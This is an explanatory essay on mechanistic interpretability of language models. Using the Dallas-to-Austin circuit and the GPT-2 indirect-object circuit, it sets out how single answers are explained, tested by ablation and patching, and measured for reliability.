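# What a reliable explanation of an AI model's answer requires, and what it costs

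## What does it mean to explain one answer of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Engineers start with billions of random numbers, called parameters, and train the model on one task, predicting the next word in a huge body of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Nobody writes the rules by which the model answers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the engineers to a gardener who can watch a tomato plant grow without knowing how it works.

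Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a model works by examining the computations inside it and relating them to what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines the field in roughly this way. These researchers can sometimes explain why a model gave one particular answer. Explaining any answer, correctly and with a known amount of work, requires a much stronger ability, which success on a few answers does not imply.

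### From a prompt to the next word

Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A competent model continues it with "Austin".

To get there, the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In Gemma-3-4B, the small open Google model on which Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, studied the Dallas prompt, each list has 2,560 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Gemma. A layer has two sorts of part. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP blocks (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron") consist of many simple units called neurons and work on each token's list separately; much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in them. Neither sort of part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it:

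list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can examine what any single part added, and much of their hope of breaking the computation into parts depends on this. Information travels only forwards through the text, so the list at "Dallas" can contain information from "the capital of the state containing" but not from the "is" that follows.

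After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities, so a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of 92 per cent. For a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure.

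An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that part of the model computes while answering a prompt. Activations change with every prompt, unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

### Why a full record is not an explanation

Anyone who has the model on their own machine can record all of this. For Gemma, the residual stream comes to 87,040 numbers per token (34 layers times 2,560), and the heads and blocks add more. In one sense the record is a perfect account, since repeating the arithmetic gives "Austin" again. But as Quanta Magazine points out, it doesn't help predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

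The quantity of numbers is part of the problem, but keeping better track of them would not solve it, because they aren't labeled with what they represent. We usually can't match each neuron to a single concept either. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons as often mixing many unrelated concepts. One suspected reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

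A record of the model's activations doesn't separate those that led to "Austin" from those that merely occurred at the same time. Someone who asks why the model answered "Austin" usually wants to know what would have had to be different for it to answer something else. An explanation therefore leaves out nearly all the activations, and whether it is right depends on the few it keeps.

### Features, circuits and interventions

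A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds, more or less closely, to a concept a person can name. The pattern may be a direction, meaning a fixed set of weights over the 2,560 numbers. The weighted sum is high when the text concerns, for example, Texas. Occasionally the pattern is a single neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Its machine-written description concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By rescaling this neuron to between zero and twice its normal strength, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", on more than half of their 50 questions of the Dallas type.

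Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict when the concept is present and to causally affect what the model does with that concept. They also warn that a model with one such feature may have others for the same concept.

A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues used an automatic procedure to find 257 neurons with a large estimated influence on the output. They then picked 23 by hand that had particularly meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The diagram that a reader sees therefore shows less than a tenth of the neurons in the traced circuit, chosen because they were easy to interpret.

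Researchers test whether such a diagram is true of the model by intervening, which means deliberately changing an activation to see what happens to the output. Two kinds of intervention are common.

Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero, or to its average over many inputs, so that it no longer carries anything specific to this prompt. Setting the layer-23 neuron to zero is an ablation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which made the Dallas prompt a standard example, describes a stronger intervention on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that forced whole groups of features to negative values. With the "Dallas" features suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. With the "say a capital" features suppressed, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Quanta Magazine reports cases of self-repair, in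 which other components took over the function of a part that researchers had switched off. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the part did nothing.

Patching replaces an activation with its value on another input. Zahedi and colleagues ran the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas, copied the list of numbers at the city's token in one layer, and pasted it over the list at "Dallas". This changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. Pasting at the final token, "is", changed the answer only from layer 25 on. Evidently, whatever matters about the city moves from the city's name to the end of the sentence around that depth.

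### Does the model go through "Texas"?

The proposed explanation of "Austin" is that the model first represents "Texas", then combines it with "capital" to produce "Austin". The rival explanation is that the model recalls Dallas and Austin together, without representing Texas.

The rival explanation, a direct link from Dallas to Austin, is plausible. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that when two linked facts appear together in training, a model can learn to go directly from the first item to the last. A name in the question can also suggest the answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) excludes questions such as the one about the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, because the word "Washington" alone probably appears often enough near "The Star-Spangled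 Banner" to suggest it. Dallas and Austin must also appear together on many pages.

Both accounts predict the same answer, so the answer alone cannot show which is right, but changing the intermediate step can. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and switched on "California" features that they had found with the Oakland version of the prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues made the corresponding swap at the city's token in Gemma for 40 pairs of American cities and got the new state's capital in 92 per cent of them. If the models had only memorised which capital goes with each city, changing the state would not have changed the answer in this way. Gemma's mistakes also suggest that it uses an intermediate step. It got only 25 of 46 American questions right, and in most of its errors, on these and on similar questions about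 cities elsewhere, it stopped at the intermediate step or earlier, for instance by answering "Florida" for Tampa or just repeating the city.

The rival explanation, that the model memorised the city and its capital as a pair, still holds in a weaker form. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When Gemma was tested on cities outside the United States, the capital became readable in the activations at the final token no later than the country did in 77 per cent of cases. This is what we would expect if the model had memorised the pair. But swapping the country at the city's token still redirected the answer 98 per cent of the time. The swap proves that a route through the country exists and can produce the answer, but it does not measure how much of the original answer came that way. That share is also unknown for the Dallas prompt.

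*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the circuit behind this question particularly well understood, and notes that analyses of Claude Haiku, a second closed model and Llama 3.1 8B found very similar two-step circuitry. That makes it a good example to learn from, but it also makes explanation look easier than it usually is, because the prompt is nine words long, the answer is a single word, and the step in the middle has a name.

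### What different explanations claim

Someone who wants "Austin" explained can get four rather different things, and they commit their authors to different claims.

Input attribution scores the words of the prompt by their influence on the output. "Dallas" and "capital" would presumably score high whether or not the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because the method relates only the prompt to the output. Barez and colleagues add that different scoring methods can give substantially different results for the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's own parameters, even though they are meant to explain that model.

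An account of the model's internal parts makes further claims about the intermediate steps and what each part contributed. Researchers often present these claims as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. The account also implies what should happen under ablation and patching, so other people can run those experiments and see whether it is wrong.

A user can also ask the model to explain its own answer. A chatbot asked why it answered "Austin" will very likely reply that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Both facts are true regardless of how the model computed its answer. The reply is evidence about that computation only if the model has some access to its own workings, and Barez and colleagues list such access among the field's unproven hypotheses.

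Finally, researchers can translate activations into words, either with a fixed readout formula or with an activation verbaliser, a second model trained to describe them. The claim is then that certain information is present at a certain place. The model may not use the information there, as the Dallas prompt shows. In Gemma, "Texas" is readable at the token "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the final token, "is". Swapping in another state at "Dallas" changes the answer, as described above. When Zahedi and colleagues made the same swap at the final token, they got the new state's capital in at most 8 per cent of the American pairs; on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "California" rather than a capital. A map of readable words would show "Texas" in both places but not this difference.

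### One answer, one task, one model

In this research, "an answer" nearly always means one token. Barez and colleagues write that most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind a specific token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise. These methods suit the answer "Austin" because it is a single token, but a chatbot's 300-word reply consists of several hundred predictions, each depending on the ones before.

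Even for single tokens, researchers pursue two separate aims. *Query Circuits* (2025) distinguishes local interpretation, which traces how a model handles one user's input, from global interpretation, which works out how it implements a skill in general. Work on skills starts from a set of similar prompts and looks for one circuit that the model uses for all of them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that this approach assumes, usually without stating it, that a single mechanism implements the whole task. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because researchers have seen models follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that look arbitrary.

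How far an explanation of one answer applies to other examples of the same task can depend on the size of the parts it names. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five small models, extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. Each circuit consisted of the top 10 per cent of parts by estimated influence. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which number between 234 and 1,188 in these models, a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. When the parts were individual neurons, the figure was 3.9 per cent.

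Many of the large parts that circuits share seem to be ones the model needs for almost any task, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Using the same method of estimating influence, Li and Subramani found that knocking out a different task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task nearly as much as knocking out its own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Knocking out neuron circuits did far more damage to their own task than to others, but those circuits hardly repeated from one example to the next. An explanation detailed enough to be specific to the Dallas question may therefore not hold for the Tampa question, and a coarser explanation that covers both may have little to do with capitals.

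An explanation of a whole model would have to cover every prompt anyone might type, and nobody has one for any model in commercial use. Explaining any single answer on request would require less, but the method would still have to give a correct local explanation of whichever answer someone picks, including the many that no researcher would have chosen as an example.

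## What separates a possible explanation from a reliable one?

Swapping "Texas" for "California" inside a model gives good evidence that an explanation of its answer to the Dallas prompt is at least partly true. Because researchers picked that prompt themselves, the result gives almost no evidence about how often the same methods would succeed on other answers. Reliability therefore involves two claims. One is that an explanation describes what the model did, though the evidence may only show what a model could have done. The other is that a method produces such explanations for most answers at a stated effort, and researchers may have shown only that it worked on a few.

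### How it could work and how it does work

In *Explaining Why and Explaining How* (1957), the philosopher William Dray discussed a puzzle about a baseball game on the radio. The announcer reported that a fielder had caught a ball high up at the centre-field fence. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't understand how he had reached it. The fielder had run up a ladder to a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field. Dray called this explaining how-possibly. It removes the listeners' reason for thinking that the catch was impossible, which is all they wanted, but it doesn't show that the catch had to happen.

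A language model can be puzzling in the same way. How can a program that only predicts the next word name the capital of a state that the prompt never mentions? "It could work out the state first and then the capital" is a good answer to that question, even if the model in question has only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Craver uses the term "how-possibly" differently, for a loosely constrained conjecture about a mechanism whose parts may not even exist. A how-actually model describes the real parts, what they do and how they are organised. How-plausibly models fall between the two and fit what is already known. Philosophers disagree about whether a how-possibly explanation can be complete. Pearson (2018) contrasts David Resnik, who thinks it cannot, with those who want to recover Dray's view that it can. They disagree partly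 because they are asking different questions. Dray's fielder really did climb the ladder, whereas Craver is worried about mechanisms that someone has made up. A person who wants to know why an AI model gave a particular answer needs a how-actually explanation.

Good predictions don't show that an explanation is reliable. Ptolemy's system predicts where the planets will appear without explaining why they move. Craver's main example is the equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve. The equations reproduce the impulse and apply to many other neurons and species, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain it. Part of the mathematics described "activation particles" in the cell membrane, which were a convenient fiction. The explanation came later, when other researchers identified the channels that let ions through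 the membrane.

Craver lists several signs that a part is real. It has stable properties, and independent methods detect it. Experimenters can use it to change other parts. It exists under ordinary conditions as well as in contrived experiments, and it makes a difference to the phenomenon. The "Texas" step does fairly well on this list. Replacing it changes the answer, and different teams have found it as features, as neurons and as readable words, although each team worked on a different model.

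Craver also warns about filler terms, verbs such as "encode", "process" and "represent" that hide a gap in an explanation. For example, "The model represents Texas and combines it with 'capital'" may well be true, but it leaves out how the combining works. A reader who doesn't notice the gap will think they understand more than they do.

### Convincing and correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A chatbot's own explanation of why it answered "Austin" is highly plausible regardless of what produced the answer.

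Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will weigh reasons that played no part in the prediction. They suggest this may be the worst case, since a judge with no explanation would at least know that the reasons were missing.

They conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. If the raters understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers also shouldn't grade an explanation by comparing it with the reasons a person would consider correct, because wrong answers need explaining too. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Tampa, Gemma answered "Florida", and correct geographical reasoning can't explain that mistake.

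Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation that is simpler than the model's computation must lose information, so it will diverge from what the model does on some inputs, and a critic who looks for such an input will find one. They doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful interpretation. They call for measures of how faithful a method's explanations are, and how likely they are to be faithful, for particular tasks, groups of inputs or single inputs.

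### A success rate at a budget

One way to make "how likely" exact, and to add the cost, is a success rate at budget b, or S(b):

S(b) = the probability that an answer drawn at random from a stated population receives, within b hours of work, an explanation that passes stated tests

The hours include failed attempts and checking. S(b) never falls as the budget grows, but it may never reach 100 per cent. Suppose a method explains 30 per cent of answers within 5 hours, 45 per cent within 50 hours and 46 per cent within 500. The last 450 hours per answer add only one percentage point, and more than half of the answers remain unexplained at any realistic budget. Someone who knew only the average time per successful explanation would miss this.

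The population of answers a method is measured on matters as much as the budget. Suppose a method succeeds on 60 per cent of one-word factual answers and 5 per cent of everything else. If a tenth of a chatbot's answers are one-word facts, the method's success rate over all answers is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5 per cent. Both 60 and 10.5 per cent are correct success rates, but they apply to different populations.

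To estimate S(b), researchers would draw answers at random, spend up to b hours on each and count how many explanations pass. Say they draw 40 answers and 10 pass. The estimate is 25 per cent, but another 40 answers would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

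where p is the observed share, n the number of answers and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.25 and n = 40, it runs from about 14 to 40 per cent. The method might work on one answer in seven or on two in five. With 100 successes in 400 answers the interval would narrow to about 21 to 29 per cent, for ten times the labour. Even ten successes in ten random answers would leave the lower end at 72 per cent.

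S(b) counts all explanations that pass the tests, including any false ones the tests miss. If two of the ten passing explanations were wrong, a user who received one of the ten at random would have a one-in-five chance of being misled.

### Why case studies cannot supply the rate

Nearly all published explanations are successes, however often the method actually works. Suppose one method works on 80 per cent of answers and another on 5 per cent, and the developers of each want three good examples for a paper. The first group will need about four attempts (3 ÷ 0.8) and the second about 60 (3 ÷ 0.05). Both papers will show three good examples, so readers cannot tell from the examples which method is more reliable.

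Reporting every failure would solve only part of this problem, because researchers also choose which prompts to try. They have good reasons to prefer tractable prompts like the Dallas one, so a complete record would give the success rate only for prompts that looked promising to an expert. Converting that into a rate for ordinary prompts would require knowing how the two groups differ, and finding out would require a random sample of ordinary prompts.

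More case studies don't help either, because a hundred chosen examples have the same bias as three. They may even mislead more because there are so many of them. A case study can show that the method works at least once, so S(b) is above zero for some population that includes the example. This is often what the developers of a new technique need to know.

### Three standards for a good explanation

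S(b) depends on what counts as passing, and people have proposed quite different standards.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers in late 2023 whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a particular choice. They defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand, whether or not the choice itself is correct. Of the 912 people who answered, 20 per cent gave it better than even odds. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning a probability of 10 to 40 per cent.

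The median respondent gave about even odds that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Because "at least some" systems is an easier condition than "typical" ones, this isn't a clean measure of the progress people expected in those fifteen years. The survey results also call for caution more generally, because only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part and wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. For example, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50 per cent for machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116.

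The definition holds up better than the forecast. It requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible, and it separates both from whether the answer was right. But it doesn't specify what share of choices must be explainable or how much work the explanations can take. A respondent who expected true reasons to be available for half of all choices, after a week of analysis, would have had no obvious option to choose. The definition also requires the AI to do the explaining, so a correct account by outside researchers wouldn't strictly count.

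*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez from Oxford, proposes judging an explanation by whether it enables an expert to identify when something is wrong. For example, a family doctor's diagnostic system links a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because that is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which the assumption fails, and so catches the mistake. Barez would measure explanations by how many errors they help experts detect.

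This standard's strength is that it concerns something people need, but an explanation can help users detect errors even if it has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg had already invented a system to show this. It highlights random meaningful words in the input when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and would catch many errors this way, even though every explanation they saw would be false.

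Barez also requires explanations to report faithfully what happened inside the model, so the highlighted commas would fail the agenda as a whole. But they would pass its measurement, so faithfulness needs a separate test. Error detection also depends on the expert. In another of the agenda's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, the model diagnoses a lung infection, and the explanation shows that it gave the flight little weight. Barez presents jet lag as the neglected alternative, but many doctors would think first of a blood clot in the lung. The same explanation could lead two readers to different corrections, or a less experienced reader to none.

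Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a different difficulty, which is how to choose between explanations that both seem to work. They cite a case in which two teams studied the same task and produced two apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradict each other. Their standard has two stages. To be valid at all, an explanation must be about the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make predictions that could turn out false. Among valid explanations, they prefer those with more "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They collect about a dozen of these from the philosophy of science and single out three:

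- Simplicity. One can count the entities in an explanation, measure the length of its description, or take the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right choice for interpretability as an open question.
- Fruitfulness, which they define as the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had seen when it was made. An account of the Dallas answer that correctly predicts what happens with Oakland has some of it.
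- Being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if small changes to it only make it worse, on a score that subtracts its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy. If someone can rescue an account from every failed prediction by adding one more feature, it is easy to vary.

By these criteria, circuits do well on causal structure and testable predictions. They do poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom ask whether the same components explain several behaviours. The framework can help choose between two rival explanations, but it doesn't define when an explanation is good enough to rely on. For S(b), someone would have to set that threshold based on the virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that some virtues conflict, as when a more accurate explanation is less simple.

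### How much must an explanation cover?

Some researchers define mechanistic interpretability as explanation through a complete causal pathway from a model's inputs to its outputs. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes this definition but adds that explanation requires distillation, a reduction to what matters. These two demands conflict. Craver observes that an ideally complete description of any complicated mechanism would be useless to people, who can't keep track of so much detail.

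Dan Hendrycks thinks mechanistic interpretability will fail because an explanation cannot be both short enough to understand and complete enough to rely on. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp fills about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the article argues, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. A short account can preserve the general pattern, but it loses the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks often lie in those cases.

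Hendrycks also cites the field's track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, much as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule.

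A model's size is a strong argument against a short explanation of the whole model, but a weaker one against a short explanation of a single answer, because most of what the model has learned is irrelevant to any one prompt. An explanation of an answer about Dallas, for example, doesn't have to cover what the model knows about tax law. But the point about unusual cases also applies to single answers. Some answers may depend on hundreds of small influences with no pattern a person could name, and no short explanation of those would be faithful. A random sample could show how common such answers are, whereas a set of case studies would probably leave them out.

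Defenders of the field reply that an explanation can be useful without being complete. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, suggests that it may be enough to explain an important part of what a model does, or the gist. The best example offered was a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early and tiny language model. The head mostly lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. That description accounted for 77 per cent of the head's contribution to the model's predictions, and a more specific version accounted for 30 to 40 per cent.

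A sceptical participant wanted an explanation to cover something like 99 per cent of a large model's performance. The sceptic estimated that, on a scale from simple word statistics to the full performance of GPT-4, the weaker GPT-3.5 already reaches about 98 per cent. An explanation that covered 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only things that much weaker models can also do, and miss whatever makes GPT-4 more dangerous. The other participant found this compelling, but replied that the two models probably differ in a few crucial places where one succeeds and the other fails, rather than evenly across all text. If so, an average over all text is a poor guide to whether anyone has explained a particular answer.

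In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also argues that interpretability is a matter of degree. He describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, though researchers had by then found only a small number of the millions of circuits that Amodei expects a model to contain.

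The two sides are partly talking about different uses. A partial explanation is enough to show that something influenced an answer. If a bank's model refuses a loan and an experiment proves that the applicant's postcode lowered the score, the applicant has grounds for complaint, however much of the computation remains unknown. Showing that the postcode had no influence is much harder, because an explanation that covers 77 per cent of the computation and doesn't include the postcode leaves 23 per cent in which it might have played a part. For the same reason, finding a fault in a model is easier than certifying that it has none. Amodei's stated goal for 2027, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems", is somewhere between the two. It doesn't require a complete account of any model, but "reliably" and "most" are claims about rates, which individual successes can't support,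 however many there are.

### What an explanation and a method each need

A reliable explanation needs a definite question, such as why the model answered "Austin" and not "Houston". It also needs evidence that the model uses the information the explanation mentions, because information can be readable in the activations without being used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does, using zebra finches as an example. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that depend on this one, so it is poor evidence that the region itself produces the song. To establish what a part does, researchers have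 to state its proposed role in advance and derive from it which quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay the same.

The explanation must also be able to fail its test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that, for systems that describe activations in ordinary words, a check that could never refute a description doesn't support it. Whoever offers the explanation should also state its scope, meaning how much of the computation it leaves out and which other prompts it should hold for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls scope "coverage" and treats it as a requirement alongside faithfulness and legibility, noting that there are trade-offs among the three. A small hand-labelled circuit may be readable but incomplete, while a huge automatically generated graph may be faithful but unreadable.

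To show that a method is reliable, researchers have to define the population of answers, draw answers from it at random, fix the budget, and report every failure along with an uncertainty interval for the result. They also have to choose the tests before they see the explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three ways of measuring faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. A team that chose its measure after seeing the explanations could therefore raise its reported success rate without explaining any more answers.

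## How is an explanation tested?

Most tests of an explanation follow one pattern. Researchers work out what the output should do if the explanation is true, change some of the model's activations, and see whether the output does it. Barez and colleagues sort the tests into five dimensions:

- Causal validity: do the named parts produce the behaviour?
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour do they account for?
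- Attribution faithfulness: do the importance scores that a method gives to parts match the effects of intervening on them?
- Stability: does the explanation survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed?
- Human interpretability: can people use the explanation to predict or repair the model?

They recommend that researchers report all five, including those on which a method does badly.

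Nearly all the tests need a number that measures the behaviour. The usual choice is the logit difference, the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. For the Dallas prompt, this could be the logit of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento". A difference of 4.0 makes "Austin" about 55 times as likely as "Sacramento".

### Removing the circuit and running it alone

Suppose a team proposes a circuit for questions like the Dallas one and measures the average logit difference under four conditions. The numbers are invented.

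| Parts left working | Score |
|---|---|
| The full model | 4.0 |
| Only the circuit | 3.5 |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.0 |
| Nothing (every part ablated) | 0.5 |

Barez and colleagues define two measures of causal validity:

necessity = 1 − (score without the circuit ÷ full score) = 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75

sufficiency = score of the circuit alone ÷ full score = 3.5/4.0 = 0.875

If necessity is high, the model, as it normally runs, depends on something in the circuit, but the team can't yet tell what. A head that only passes on the word "capital" would also have high necessity, because the later steps couldn't work without that word. If sufficiency is high, the circuit can produce most of the behaviour without prompt-specific help from the rest of the model, but the full model may not normally produce it that way.

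It would also be wrong to say that this circuit is responsible for 87.5 per cent of the score, because a model with every part ablated still scores 0.5. Perhaps "Austin" is simply the commoner word. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore subtract this baseline from both scores:

recovery = (circuit alone − baseline) ÷ (full model − baseline) = (3.5 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) ≈ 0.86

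The correction is small in this example, but it can be large. If the fully ablated model had scored 3.0, sufficiency would still be 0.875, but the circuit would have recovered only half of what ablation removed (0.5 out of 1.0). When the fully ablated model and the full model score nearly the same, the division produces meaningless numbers. CircuitKIT, a software toolkit that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, marks such results as invalid.

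A recovery of 0.86 might still be unimpressive if any circuit of the same size would do as well. Seth and colleagues compare the circuit with randomly chosen ones:

z = (circuit's score − average score of random circuits) ÷ standard deviation of the random scores

If random circuits of equal size averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the invented circuit would be 14.5 standard deviations above them.

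The team should also check whether removing the circuit damages only the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and on control behaviours. Removing the invented circuit lowers the score on capitals by 3.0 points. If it also lowered the scores on arithmetic and grammar by 0.5 points each, its specificity would be 3.0/4.0 = 0.75. Specificity depends on how many controls the team includes. A circuit that affects every behaviour equally gets 0.5 with one control and 0.1 with nine, so two specificity scores are comparable only if they use the same controls.

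All of these results depend on how the researchers ablate. Setting activations to zero, replacing them with averages and replacing them with values from another prompt are different experiments. Seth and colleagues warn that switching between them can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Their toolkit reports several ablation methods side by side.

### The GPT-2 circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known example of such testing. The paper examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3 per cent of them.

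In this explanation, some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred before. A second group uses this information to direct the attention of a third group, the "name movers", away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Together with several supporting groups, these heads form a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. The circuit includes each head only at particular words, so it contains 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position.

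To measure sufficiency, Wang and colleagues replaced every attention-head output outside these combinations with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. The circuit scored 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. But they left all the MLP blocks running, and the model can't do the task at all without the MLP blocks after the first layer, so the 26 heads don't produce the 87 per cent by themselves.

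Necessity was harder to establish. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, so their necessity by the formula above is 0.05. "Backup" heads that normally do something else had taken over, an effect called self-repair.

Redundancy makes sufficiency misleading too. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough, an explanation that names only one has a sufficiency of 1, although it leaves out half of the mechanism. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the scores. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two scores should fall together. The scores did fall together when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the name movers. But when they searched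 for the sets that would drive the scores furthest apart, they found a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. The full model could evidently still do much of the task using parts that the explanation omits.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the more detailed circuit's was 0.46 away. Someone who looked only at this gap would have preferred the less complete explanation. Wang and colleagues found the simpler circuit's weakness when they removed random sets of heads.

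The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by identifying the name that isn't repeated, then repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, which should have done no harm, the figure was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. Still, it used prompts unlike those they had built the explanation from, and the prediction could easily have failed.

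### Swapping one step of the computation

Researchers use interchange interventions to test what a part of the model does, not just whether it matters. These are patching experiments with a precise prediction, such as the swap of "Texas" for "California". Researchers write their hypothesis as a short series of steps and match each step to particular features in the model.

Mueller and colleagues use addition as an example. The hypothesis is that the model works out whether to carry a one and then adds it to the tens digit. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so someone who added 17 and 25 but used the carry from the other sum would get 32 instead of 42. The researchers run the model on 30 + 47, copy the features that supposedly hold the carry, and paste them into its run on 17 + 25. If the model now answers 32, the hypothesis passes the test. General damage to the model would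 rarely produce exactly this mistake, so the test is more demanding than ablation.

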